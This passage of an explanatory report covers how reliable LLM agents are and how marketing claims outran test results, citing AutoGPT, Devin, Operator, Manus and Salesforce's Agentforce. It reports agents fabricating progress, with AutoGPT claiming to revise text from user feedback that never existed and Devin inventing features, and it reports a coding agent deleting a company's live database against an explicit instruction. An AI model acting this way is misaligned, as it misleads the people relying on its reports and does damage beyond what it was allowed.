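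METR expects the horizons for high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon. This is compatible with the Princeton group's finding of slow gains in reliability, because the two groups measure different things. METR's horizons track average success as tasks get longer, while the Princeton group measures how much an agent's results vary on a fixed set of tasks. If a new model succeeds in four out of five attempts at a task that its predecessor always failed, METR's data show progress, but outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36. It returns to 1 only when a model succeeds every time. The new model may still have become nearly perfect on shorter tasks. An engineer with one fixed job for an agent can therefore reasonably expect fewer failures from better models, but METR's horizons don't measure whether the agent will recognize the failures that remain or how it will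 handle a request in unfamiliar words.

### Two smaller studies

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combined reworded instructions and faults in one test of 20 tasks, such as booking meetings and processing returns. With the original instructions, agents using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs. When Gupta replaced words, reordered the requirements and added irrelevant details and corrections, their success rate fell to 88.1%, which is 14 more failures in 160 runs. GPT-4o performed about as well but cost 82 times as much.

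The test also compared two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, while Reflexion also has the model reflect on its failures before it tries again. ReAct, the simpler design, did better, recovering from 38 of 47 faults compared with 35 of 52 for Reflexion. The agent received the error message itself, so this is a more direct test of recovery than Princeton's, though on a very small sample. The paper attributes the same declines, 7.5 percentage points for ReAct and 10 for Reflexion, to both the faults and the rewording, so it is unclear how their effects compare.

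In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested whether agents behave the same way when given the same instructions repeatedly. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, ran 19 office tasks ten times each at a temperature of 1.0, the default at most companies. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation came from the models.

The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The details they passed to those tools, such as search terms and dates, varied more, with a similarity of 0.69. This variation was largely harmless, for instance when an agent searched for "alice" instead of "Alice" in a contact list that ignores capital letters. Variation in the choice or order of tools was more closely linked to failure. Agents succeeded 90% of the time when the similarity of their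 tool sequences was at least 0.90, and 61% of the time when it was lower.

Yagubyan proposes the stability of the tool sequence as a convenient warning signal, since an engineer can measure it without knowing the right answer. The signal would be rough, because its correlation with success was 0.32, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. A hard task could also cause both unstable sequences and failures. Yagubyan also reports that 60% of the divergences between runs began in the first two tool calls, and suggests monitoring only those. But even the hard tasks took just three calls on average, so the first two made up most of the run. The result may not hold for an agent that makes hundreds of calls.

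The choice of model mattered less than the clarity of the request. On deliberately vague tasks, such as helping someone prepare for tomorrow's meetings, the similarity of the details fell from 0.72 to 0.52. Only four of the tasks were vague, but clarifying a request is easy, so it makes sense to try that before paying for another model. The study also weakly supports Princeton's finding about small models, since GPT-4.1-mini was slightly more consistent than the larger GPT-4.1 on both measures, though the margins of error overlapped.

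## How public claims about agents ran ahead of test results

The claims that made LLM agents famous were based on much weaker evidence than repeated runs of the same task. From 2023 on, developers, executives and journalists described agents as able to run a business, work as a software engineer or join a company's staff. Tests from the same period usually showed much more limited abilities. Some of the claims have since come true, mostly in software.

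### AutoGPT, 2023

In the spring of 2023, two free programs, AutoGPT (released March 30) and BabyAGI (April 2), turned OpenAI's GPT-4 into an agent that wrote its own task list and worked through it. *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, published in Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, declared autonomous agents the next "killer app" after ChatGPT. By April 21, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital, AutoGPT had more than 100,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Fortune (2023) told readers they could use BabyAGI to "create and run a content marketing business".

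AutoGPT's developer was somewhat more careful. The documentation for an April version of Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* presents the program as one of the first examples of GPT-4 "running fully autonomously". Further down, it calls the program an experiment that "may not perform well in complex, real-world business scenarios" and asks anyone who finds otherwise to share the results. By default, the program stopped for the user's approval before every action. A "continuous mode" removed this check, but the developer advised against using it.

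A reviewer at Tom's Hardware tried AutoGPT and BabyAGI that spring and found no practical use that either handled well. AutoGPT took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps to build a three-page website for an invented company. The reviewer had specified that the company collected no user data, but AutoGPT wrote a privacy policy listing the data it would collect. When asked for a Windows tutorial, AutoGPT generated a plan to test a draft on a group of users and, about ten seconds later, a report that it had revised the text based on their feedback, although there were no users. BabyAGI was supposed to write five tutorials but kept changing its list and starting again at the first.

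A much harder test for AutoGPT came in November, when Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, introduced the benchmark of assistant questions that the Princeton group later used. The full set has 466 questions at three levels of difficulty:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| AutoGPT using GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
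| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

AutoGPT answered about 22 of the 466 questions correctly. On Level 2 it did worse than GPT-4 alone, which had no web access. AutoGPT was also slightly slower than the human respondents. GPT-4 did best when a person picked its tools for each question, so letting the model choose them made the results worse in this test.

One of the GAIA paper's authors worked at AutoGPT, so the test was not hostile. Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT scored poorly partly because of the prompts and settings it used to call GPT-4, and they thought it needed to be evaluated again. Even so, AutoGPT answered only one in seven of the easiest questions correctly, far short of what running a business would require.

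### Devin, 2024

On March 12, 2024, the start-up Cognition announced Devin as the "world's first fully autonomous AI software engineer". Wu (2024) called it a "tireless, skilled teammate" in the launch post, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, and said it could carry out engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions. Most of the post consisted of demonstrations in which Devin built a website, fixed bugs, set up the training of an AI model and did a job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace.

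The post also reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of a random sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. An agent resolves a task if its changes to the code pass the project's automatic tests. The best earlier result was 1.96%, or 4.80% for a model that had been told which files to edit. Devin's score was a large advance, but the agent described as a "software engineer" still failed about six tasks out of seven.

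Three days later, Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) stated that Devin had resolved 79 of 570 issues, with a limit of 45 minutes for each. In one failed task, Devin had to add an option to every dataset in a software library. It changed several of them correctly but missed two, so the tests failed. Cognition wrote at the end of the report that "agents are still in their infancy." It also conceded that neither of the earlier results was strictly comparable, because they came from language models that could not explore the code. The news site The Decoder pointed out that the comparison also left out newer models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4 Turbo.

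The demonstrations held up less well than the score. In April 2024 Carl Brown, a veteran software developer, examined the Upwork video and concluded that Devin had not done the job the client advertised. Devin had instead written code with errors and then fixed them. According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, the client later released a video that supported Brown.

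Few outsiders could check these claims until December 2024, when Cognition opened Devin to the public at $500 a month. Three staff members of the research lab Answer.AI then used it for a month on their own work. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) report that it succeeded at three of 20 tasks and failed at 14, with three inconclusive results.

Their first attempts went well. Devin copied data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, guiding the user through each menu needed to set up access. It also built a planet tracker for a user who gave all the instructions by phone. After that, most tasks failed, including some that resembled the early successes. Asked to put several applications into a single Railway deployment, which the hosting service does not allow, Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that did not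 exist. It made a colour theme for a web page that seemed to work, but when the user tried to change it, they found the page was showing the default colours. One team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature before giving up and writing it by hand in about 90 minutes.

Husain and colleagues worried less about the failure rate than about being unable to predict which tasks would fail. Devin could do some small jobs, but the team could do those faster themselves, and they expected it to fail at the larger jobs that might have saved them time. They went back to Cursor, a code editor in which the developer directs the model step by step.

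The team tried only twenty tasks, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. They also chose the tasks, ran each one once and judged the results themselves. An engineer at Liquid AI had a similar experience, though. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) reports that Devin fully succeeded on one of ten tasks, the simplest, and partly on another, at a cost of $212.

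Devin's 15% success rate in Answer.AI's tests is close to the 13.86% that Cognition had published nine months earlier. The match is partly a coincidence, because the tasks were different and Cognition had updated Devin between the two tests. But a buyer who ignored the videos and used the benchmark score to predict Devin's success rate would have been about right.

Critics exaggerated too. TweakTown reported an 85% failure rate by counting the three inconclusive tasks as failures, while the trial's own figure was 70%. The engineer at Liquid AI had changed their mind by April 2025. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (tuliren, 2025) describes Devin as worth $500 a month even for personal projects, and as like having three to five interns for each engineer. Devin still failed as soon as a task became slightly more complex, but it was useful because an engineer checked and finished its work.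 This also limited how many tasks one person could give it at a time.

### The 2025 forecasts, Operator and Manus

In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies" (VentureBeat, 2025). He did not define "materially". Others made stronger claims. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* quotes OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, who expected ChatGPT to start "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling in forms and booking hotels. The news site Axios summed this up as "2025 is the year of AI agents." Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, spoke of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

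Later that month, as rumours spread that OpenAI had already built human-level AI, Altman also told enthusiasts to lower their expectations, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent that uses its own web browser to look at pages, type, click and scroll. The company called it a research preview and at first offered it only to Pro subscribers in the United States. In July, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT under the name ChatGPT agent.

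The company published test results on the same day. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the model behind Operator completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, compared with 72.4% for people. It reached 87% on a benchmark of tasks on real websites. The Decoder reported that, according to OpenAI, the model still had trouble with presentations and calendars. These results gave little reason to expect Operator to do an office job that year.

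Manus, a Chinese product, followed in March, promoted as the first fully autonomous "general agent". Some commentators compared its importance for China to that of DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap model had surprised the industry in January. *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype* (Lazzaro, 2025), an article in Fortune, reported that users then found Manus unreliable. The article gives no failure rate for Manus, but it cites a CB Insights survey of more than 40 companies that had bought various agents. Nearly half of the companies named reliability as a problem, though the survey does not show how often their agents failed.

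A year after Altman's forecast, Newport concluded that it had not come true. Coding agents had become impressive, but nothing comparable had appeared for other work. In one of Newport's examples, ChatGPT agent spent 14 minutes trying to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website.

### A study of 102 products and 31 users

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, is the most detailed comparison between the marketing of agents and people's experience with them. The researchers reviewed how companies advertise agents, then watched people use two of them. They released a first version in 2025 and presented the final paper at a conference in May 2026.

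The researchers collected 102 products for the review from online directories, a list published by Google Cloud, and web searches. They included any product that its seller or a directory described as an AI agent for the general public, and excluded tools for developers and other specialists. Two of them sorted the advertised uses into three overlapping groups: operating other software, creating things such as slides or documents, and finding or analysing information.

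Sellers advertised 98 of the 102 products for retrieving information, but only 36 for automation and 18 for controlling other software directly, so at least 48 were advertised for neither automation nor direct control. The sample even included Netflix's recommendation system. Shome and colleagues do not present the sample as complete, and they recorded sellers' claims without testing whether each product was an agent in the technical sense.

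For the second part, 31 people each spent an hour on a video call and attempted two tasks of up to 20 minutes with Operator or Manus, thinking aloud as they worked. The three possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent before.

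They generally completed the tasks with reasonable success and liked the agents. After each task they filled in a standard usability questionnaire, which produces a score out of 100:

| Task | Operator | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday planning | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Spending $2,000 | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Making slides | 69.8 | 90.6 |

Each average comes from only 9 to 13 people. Given three comparisons, only the difference for slides is unlikely to be due to chance. That difference also has an obvious cause, since websites for making presentations often blocked Operator, probably because they had detected a bot.

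Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error of this kind. Operator usually froze without an error message, and many participants did not notice that anything had gone wrong. Some blamed themselves or their computer's security settings.

Shome and colleagues sorted the difficulties into five barriers:

- **Wrong expectations.** Participants did not know what the agents could do or how much to tell them, so they felt that everything depended on the first prompt. When Operator asked one of them to take control and sign in to Google Slides, the participant thought it was handing back the whole job.
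- **Unearned trust.** The agents asked for passwords and made personal choices without checking. One participant complained that the agent chose a hotel room without asking whether to book one bed or two.
- **One style of collaboration.** Some people wanted to shape each slide and others wanted only the finished deck, but the agents mostly assumed the latter. Several participants wanted a pause or stop button. One asked for a talk about bats and got a series of photographs with hardly any text, as if the speaker were already an expert.
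- **Too much communication.** Manus's detailed logs buried the important steps. Participants also struggled to put their own preferences into words, for instance how they weigh air miles, the number of stops and the time of day when they choose a flight.
- **Poor self-assessment.** The agents repeated failed actions without recognizing that they were stuck. Manus recommended courses that did not exist.

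The fifth barrier matches the poor discrimination that the Princeton group measured, but here it affected people who had no other way to tell that something was wrong.

The study has clear limits as evidence about reliability. The researchers had checked beforehand that the tasks were simple and feasible, and they report no exact completion rate. They had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether participants would have done better with a chatbot or on their own. They tested only two products, which is too few to estimate how many of the other 100 fall short of their advertising. The simple tasks probably made the agents look better than they would in daily work, and their novelty may have done the same, but experienced users would have avoided some of the confusion.

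Shome and colleagues expect some of the problems to fade as models improve and people get used to agents. They argue that others will remain, because anyone who delegates work to an agent has to set its limits, follow its progress and recover from its mistakes. Their prediction is plausible, but they tested products from 2025, so their results cannot settle whether it is right.

### How the gap arose

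**Selected demonstrations.** A video of an agent completing a task shows that it can do the task, but almost nothing about how reliably. If an agent has a 14% chance of success on each task, the chance that it completes at least one of 20 is 95%, so its maker will nearly always have a success to show, but customers will also encounter the failures. Wu did not say how many tasks Devin had tried before Cognition chose its examples. Anecdotes of failure have the same weakness. ChatGPT agent's 14 minutes with a drop-down menu show that it can fail badly, but not how often it does.

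An agent's performance can vary widely between tasks, which a single average score doesn't show. In the GAIA paper, GPT-4 with plugins scored 15% overall, which combines 30% on the easiest questions with zero on the hardest. The model behind Operator scored 87% on one benchmark and 38.1% on another. Both scores are accurate, but a reader who sees only one will get the wrong idea of the product. Answer.AI could not have used Devin's 13.86% score to choose which of its 20 tasks to try.

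Every issue in SWE-bench has a known solution and tests that check for it, whereas the Railway task had no solution, which a competent engineer would have reported within the hour. Such benchmarks also don't measure much of what an employer cares about. In Answer.AI's trials, Devin failed one task by writing code so tangled that the user gave up reading it, and several others because it could not learn the team's own tools and conventions. METR's tasks have the same two limitations as SWE-bench.

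METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, meaning an even chance of success on a task of that length. The figure was easy to mistake for 12 hours of dependable work.

According to Lazzaro, some companies use "agent" for systems that work independently and others for systems that follow a predefined workflow. A buyer who reads about a coding agent's test results may then expect similar results from a customer-service chatbot. That expectation makes it profitable to sell an ordinary chatbot or automation product as an agent, a practice called agent washing.

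Claims can run ahead of test results in these ways without anyone lying. Cognition and OpenAI published low scores along with their announcements, and AutoGPT's developer listed its weaknesses. The claims were wrong mainly when people mistook a product's best result for its typical one.

### Which claims came true

The claims about software have held up best, although they were premature. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Wu's description of a teammate that makes thousands of decisions fits these agents much better than it fitted Devin at launch.

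General assistants have also improved a great deal. The best agent in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) correctly answered 64.8% of GAIA's public questions, two years after AutoGPT answered about 5% of the full set. Leaked answers may explain some of this gain, because copies have appeared on websites that agents can visit, but they are very unlikely to explain all of it.

Weil's forecast that ChatGPT would do things in the real world was right about the product but about a year too early for most people. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and on December 2 opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, December 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company's competing agent, Muse, gained more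 than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026).

Agents have therefore improved more than some sceptics expected. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Newport that language models would never deliver what the industry had promised for agents, and called the products "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". He was wrong about software, at least, since the agents that now do a day's programming are built on language models. In 2023 the reviewer at Tom's Hardware judged the agents useless for the moment but predicted, more accurately, that they would improve as the models did. Newport's verdict was fair for 2025, but it is now out of date.

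Expectations of agents still exceed the evidence when the work can't be checked by a program. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its staff on any of the tasks it drew from its own work. The evidence that an agent can replace an employee across a whole job is therefore weak, although the same models are very good at parts of many jobs.

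The evidence for consumer agents is also thin. Ten million accounts show that people want such an agent, but they don't measure how often it buys the wrong thing. Knowing the error rate matters more here than it did for Operator's slides, because a mistaken purchase or email takes effect before the user sees it.

Answer.AI's main complaint about Devin was that nobody could tell in advance which tasks it would fail. That problem has proved harder to fix than the failures themselves. In the Princeton group's GAIA tests, newer models answered far more questions correctly but were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

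## How marketing and press coverage affect design decisions

Exaggerated claims about agents affect engineering when they reach the people who set budgets, define an agent's job or choose its permissions. Public descriptions can influence technical choices in at least five ways: through budget labels, the image of an agent as a digital worker, ready-made software parts, default settings and adoption targets. The evidence mostly shows that certain descriptions and designs occur together, and rarely that one caused the other.

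### The label "agent" in budgets

A company that budgets for "agents" has chosen a type of software before examining the task. The advisory firm Gartner (June 2025) warned that many uses then sold as agentic did not need an agent. It recommended agents for work that involves decisions, ordinary automation for routine workflows, and assistants for simple retrieval. By that rule, an airline that only wants to email boarding passes should buy ordinary automation, even if the money comes from its agent budget.

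Gartner also accused many vendors of agent washing, which means relabelling products such as chatbots as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agent vendors sold real agents, but didn't explain how it counted them. Agent washing wastes money, but it doesn't necessarily make a system riskier, since a relabelled chatbot has less autonomy than its buyer expects. Using a real agent for a job that a short script could do adds a source of error.

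In the same press release, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Gartner sells advice on avoiding such failures, and the release contains no count of cancelled projects. Its only survey data came from a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, of whom 19% reported significant investment in agents and 42% reported conservative investment. Despite expecting these cancellations, Gartner also predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028.

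Gartner (2026) also forecast in May that 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps discovered only after something went wrong. The similar number doesn't confirm the earlier forecast, because this one counts enterprises instead of projects, and a demoted agent may keep working with less autonomy.

Companies that bought "agents" usually kept human oversight. When Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT leaders in May and June 2025, 75% were at least piloting some form of agent, but only 15% were considering fully autonomous ones.

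### From a function to a job role

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, promised a "limitless digital workforce" when it launched its agent platform, Agentforce. It announced ready-made agents with job titles such as sales coach and personal shopper (Salesforce, 2024).

Describing an agent by a job title can suggest that it needs broader access than describing it by its function. Software that matches invoices to purchase orders needs to read two sets of records, while an "accounts payable clerk" might seem to need the inbox, the ledger and the payment system as well. Designers can still limit the access of an agent that has a job title. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI employee, Heath Ledger, that has a job description and monthly performance reviews but can't release a payment without a manager's approval.

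People may also overestimate an agent because of how they judge ability. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) proposes that people predict what an AI can do the way they would for a person. It is safe to assume that a lawyer who can draft a difficult contract can also file it in the right folder, but it isn't safe to assume the same of an agent.

In a randomized experiment, Wiles and colleagues gave 813 human-resources and finance managers 20 minutes to review identical documents with planted errors. They told some managers that the drafts came from an AI tool, some that they came from an AI employee called "ALEX-3", and the rest that they came from a human employee called Alex. Across all the managers, this label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome.

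The researchers did find effects among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on an organizational chart, who made up 23% of the 1,261 managers in the initial survey. In that group, the "AI employee" label lowered the score for finding errors from 0.44 to 0.37, or about 16%. Managers also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. Requests for a further review rose from 50% to about 72%, though some of these may have been sensible, because the study rewarded managers for asking when they had caught fewer than half of the errors.

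In June 2026, *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026) in MIT Technology Review reported that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work came from an “AI employee”. The article did not mention that the experiment had found this effect only in one group of managers. If that group made up 23% of those who finished the experiment, only about 60 of its members saw each label. The results come from a preliminary draft of March 2026 and need repeating.

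The experiment gives some evidence that presenting AI as a worker weakens human review, but the label made little difference to how much decision-making authority managers recommended giving to AI. One of the researchers, Matthew Kropp, told Fortune (2026) that software can't be accountable, so a person has to be responsible for the process.

### Ready-made parts and default settings

Frameworks, the software kits from which developers assemble agents, make some designs much easier to build than others. Salesforce's Agentforce came with a tool for creating agents for any role or industry with little coding. Customers used it to build more than 10,000 agents at the company's 2024 conference, according to SalesTechStar's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Is Here*. The figure shows how easy it had become to add an agent, but it doesn't measure how many of those agents were needed.

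A framework can also add layers that the developer didn't ask for. According to a later Salesforce guide for software architects, even a simple exchange in the first version of Agentforce took at least three calls to the model: one to choose the relevant part of the agent, one to choose an action and one to write the reply. Tasks with several steps took five or more. Developers couldn't skip the model for steps that needed no judgment, although each call added cost, delay and another chance for the agent to do something different. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* warned in 2024 that frameworks can tempt developers to add complexity when a simpler design would be enough.

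Default permissions determine what an agent can do without approval for users who don't change them. AutoGPT's approval prompts and Claude Code's automatic screening of tool calls are both defaults, but neither example proves that marketing determined the setting. A company might loosen a default because its tests have improved or because users were already approving almost everything.

### Targets for adoption

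Marc Benioff launched Agentforce with the aim of "one billion agents" by the end of 2025. In early 2026, Salesforce said that more than 18,500 customers were adopting or deploying it, so a billion agents would have meant an average of about 54,000 per customer.

A target for the number of agents rewards the wrong designs, because a team can get closer to it by splitting one job among five agents but not by replacing an agent with ten lines of code. This is an argument about incentives, however, and there is little evidence of how often buyers set such targets or how their engineers respond.

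In Gartner's 2025 survey, only 14% of IT leaders strongly agreed that their technical staff, business users and leadership were aligned on which problems AI should solve. Organizations without a shared understanding were nearly twice as likely to name office productivity as an area where agents would matter most. Gartner's analyst regards this as the default choice of companies that don't know what they want agents to do. This evidence is indirect, since the survey measured alignment and not targets, and the correlation can't show which came first.

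### Salesforce's move toward scripted rules

Agentforce is the best-documented case of a company changing a design it had advertised. At launch, Salesforce promoted a service agent that could handle a wide range of problems "without preprogrammed scenarios". The first version largely fit that description. The model interpreted each message and chose each action, and no code guaranteed the order of the steps.

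The architects' guide lists the problems this caused. The same request could lead to different actions on different runs, so an agent that passed its tests could behave differently with real customers. Agents also lost information customers had already given, or returned to finished steps. Companies in regulated industries could not show an auditor that every transaction had followed the same process.

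According to Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine*, a company agent that quizzed sales staff fixated on minor technical details, and its customer-service agent recommended competitors' software. The company first told the service agent never to mention another company's product. That made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned, so the team replaced the ban with a more flexible instruction to act in the customer's best interest while maintaining its identity as a Salesforce employee.

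For processes with a strict order, Salesforce introduced Agent Script, a programming language in which the developer specifies which steps run as ordinary code and which go to the model. The guide uses a bank transfer as an example. Code checks the accounts and the amount, then compares the amount with the transfer limit. It sets a variable named `validation_passed` to true only if every check passes. Until then, the platform leaves the transfer tool off the list it gives the model, so the model can't call it. If the amount is too high, the model explains the customer's options.

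The guide tells developers never to let the model set that variable, because the check would then depend on the model again. Scripts can also contain mistakes. For example, if the variable stays true after a transfer, the tool remains available and the model may call it again, so the code has to withdraw the tool after its first use. Agentforce still uses a model for conversation and judgment, but these rules make it much more like a workflow.

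Journalists presented Salesforce's change as a loss of faith in language models. In December 2025 The Information reported that the company's executives trusted the models less than they had a year earlier. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* and Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* quote a marketing executive, Sanjna Parulekar, in slightly different words with the same meaning. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan that the company wanted more control and had not lost trust. He also said that models reason less consistently as processes become more complex, and that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or healthcare. *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy* criticized the press for treating the change as a surrender.

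Both descriptions are partly right. Salesforce kept language models but stopped relying on them to keep a process in order. The December story can't have prompted the change, because Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025) had already covered Agent Script in October. Salesforce attributes the change to experience with real deployments. That is plausible, though the company has an interest in describing the old version's faults, since it is selling the new one. Its documents don't show whether the advertising shaped the original design or merely described it.

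### What a headline suggests fixing

News reports often describe a technical failure as if it were an employee's misconduct. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) had a headline that ended "Then Apologized". A line below it wrongly stated that Anthropic operated Cursor, the coding tool involved, when Anthropic had supplied only the model.

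The agent already had an instruction not to take destructive actions without permission, so a firmer instruction would rely on the control that had just failed. Yet a firmer instruction or a better-behaved model is the obvious repair if the problem is seen as disobedience. The agent's apology is no more useful, because a model composes its explanation after the event and may give a plausible motive that had nothing to do with the action. The next session will also start without the apology unless the scaffold saves it.

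Two details later in the article point to other repairs. The agent wrote that it had been trying to fix a "credential mismatch". A credential is a password or digital key that gives a program access to a system, and an agent can delete a live database only if it can use one that permits deletion. An engineer would find that credential and replace it with one that has fewer permissions. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, also said that three months of reservations were lost, which suggests that the newest backup within reach was three months old, although the company recovered its data two days later. Engineers could fix that by making frequent backups and keeping them where the agent's credentials don't work.

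These explanations are compatible, since the agent broke a rule and had the power to do serious damage. But narrower credentials and separate backups still help if the next model breaks the same rule, and good backups also protect against human mistakes. Crane likewise blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it built safeguards, and rejected the idea that this was "a story about one bad agent."

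O'Donnell warns that AI can become a convenient scapegoat for human failures, and cites the bombing of a girls' school in Iran, which many people blamed on Claude. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, by November 2026 press reports citing US officials had attributed the bombing to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not yet released its findings. If those reports are right, replacing the model would not fix the outdated intelligence.

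The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy quotes a manager whose organization has an agent named Kevin. When the agent makes an error, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake. They would learn more by asking who gave the agent the task and what access it had.

### How strong the causal evidence is

Most of the evidence for these effects comes from vendors' documents, surveys, interviews and forecasts. The few randomized studies measured how managers reviewed documents or what they said they would do, and none followed a team as it chose an architecture.

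Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, 2025) showed each of about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain one of three two-minute videos. A video about AI's productivity benefits had no significant average effect on their plans to adopt it, probably because most already viewed AI favourably. A video about job losses reduced their intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, so about two thirds of those who saw it scored below the control group's average. The videos were about AI in general, though, not agents.

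According to Buteau's summary of *Delegating to AI* (Colaiacovo and Koning, 2026), 199 start-up founders saw either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance in customer service. The optimistic information raised their estimate of AI's performance by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to delegate the work to AI alone by about 4. Founders with similar beliefs about performance still differed widely in how much they would delegate. Information can therefore change how much autonomy people want to give an AI, but the effect was small and the choice was hypothetical. Years of advertising might have a larger effect, or almost none on people who have already used agents.

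### Cautious advice and excessive restriction

Vendors encourage caution as well as autonomy. Salesforce compares today's agents to interns and advises companies to start small, then loosen the scripts as the agents prove reliable. Even its 2024 launch announcement mentioned limits set by the customer and handovers to human staff. Some press coverage is equally practical. *Why AI agents might not be right for you* (2026), Jason Bloomberg's guest column in SiliconANGLE, mentions the horror stories in the news but bases its advice on the task. It recommends ordinary software for jobs with one right answer, such as payroll, and describes agents as more suitable for problems such as planning around the weather.

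Alarming stories could also make teams too cautious. The job-loss video shows that bad news can discourage managers from adopting AI, though nobody has run the same test with stories about deleted databases. In its 2026 forecast, Gartner warned that companies often treat agents as either fully trusted or locked down. Excessive restrictions on simple agents slow down projects and lead employees to build their own outside the approved systems. Gartner doesn't blame the press for this, but a frightening headline could easily lead a company to impose such restrictions. For example, a company that reads about PocketOS might require a manager's approval for every document summary, slowing down an agent that may be unable to delete anything.

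## Fixed workflows and model-directed agents compared

Salesforce's scripted agents are one of several ways to divide decisions between code and a model. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes five workflow patterns and the open agent loop, which differ in how much of the plan the engineer writes beforehand and in how they tend to fail.

### Five workflow patterns and the open loop

Chaining splits a task into fixed steps, with each call to the model working on the output of the last. Code sets the order of the steps and can run a check between them, which Anthropic calls a gate. To produce a long document, one call might write an outline, code might check that it has all the required headings, and another call might write the text. The model determines only the content of each piece. If an early mistake gets past the gate, every later call builds on it. A check for headings, for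 example, would not catch factual errors in the outline.

In routing, the model (or a conventional classifier) assigns each input to a category, and code sends it to the instructions and tools written for that category. A service desk might have separate branches for general questions, refunds and technical support, so an engineer can improve the refund branch without affecting the others. The weak point is the sorting, because a complaint sent to the wrong branch gets an answer to the wrong question, and a message that raises two problems may not fit any branch.

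With parallel calls, code decides how many calls to make, what each receives and how to combine the results. The calls can do different jobs, such as answering a customer and screening the same message for abuse, or they can do the same job and vote. If each of three reviewers has an independent 80% chance of spotting a security flaw, a majority will spot it about 90% of the time. Copies of one model are rarely independent, though. In METR's tests, repeated runs of a task agreed far more often than expected by chance, and three reviewers that miss the same flaws are no better than one. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) also warns of contradictory results and advises engineers to decide how to combine the answers before building anything.

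An orchestrator-worker design leaves part of the planning to the model. The orchestrator breaks the task into parts, separate worker calls carry them out, and the orchestrator combines the results. This suits program changes where nobody knows beforehand how many files will be affected. Because the model decides the subtasks, it can leave one out, and the program may then fail to run even if every worker does its part correctly.

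In each round of a generator-evaluator workflow, one model call writes or revises a draft and another judges it against set criteria. Code sets the maximum number of rounds, while the model decides what is wrong with the draft and whether it is good enough. The evaluator can miss the same errors as the generator. It can also keep finding trivial faults, which adds cost without improving the draft. Anthropic recommends using an ordinary program as the judge where possible, such as one that checks code style.

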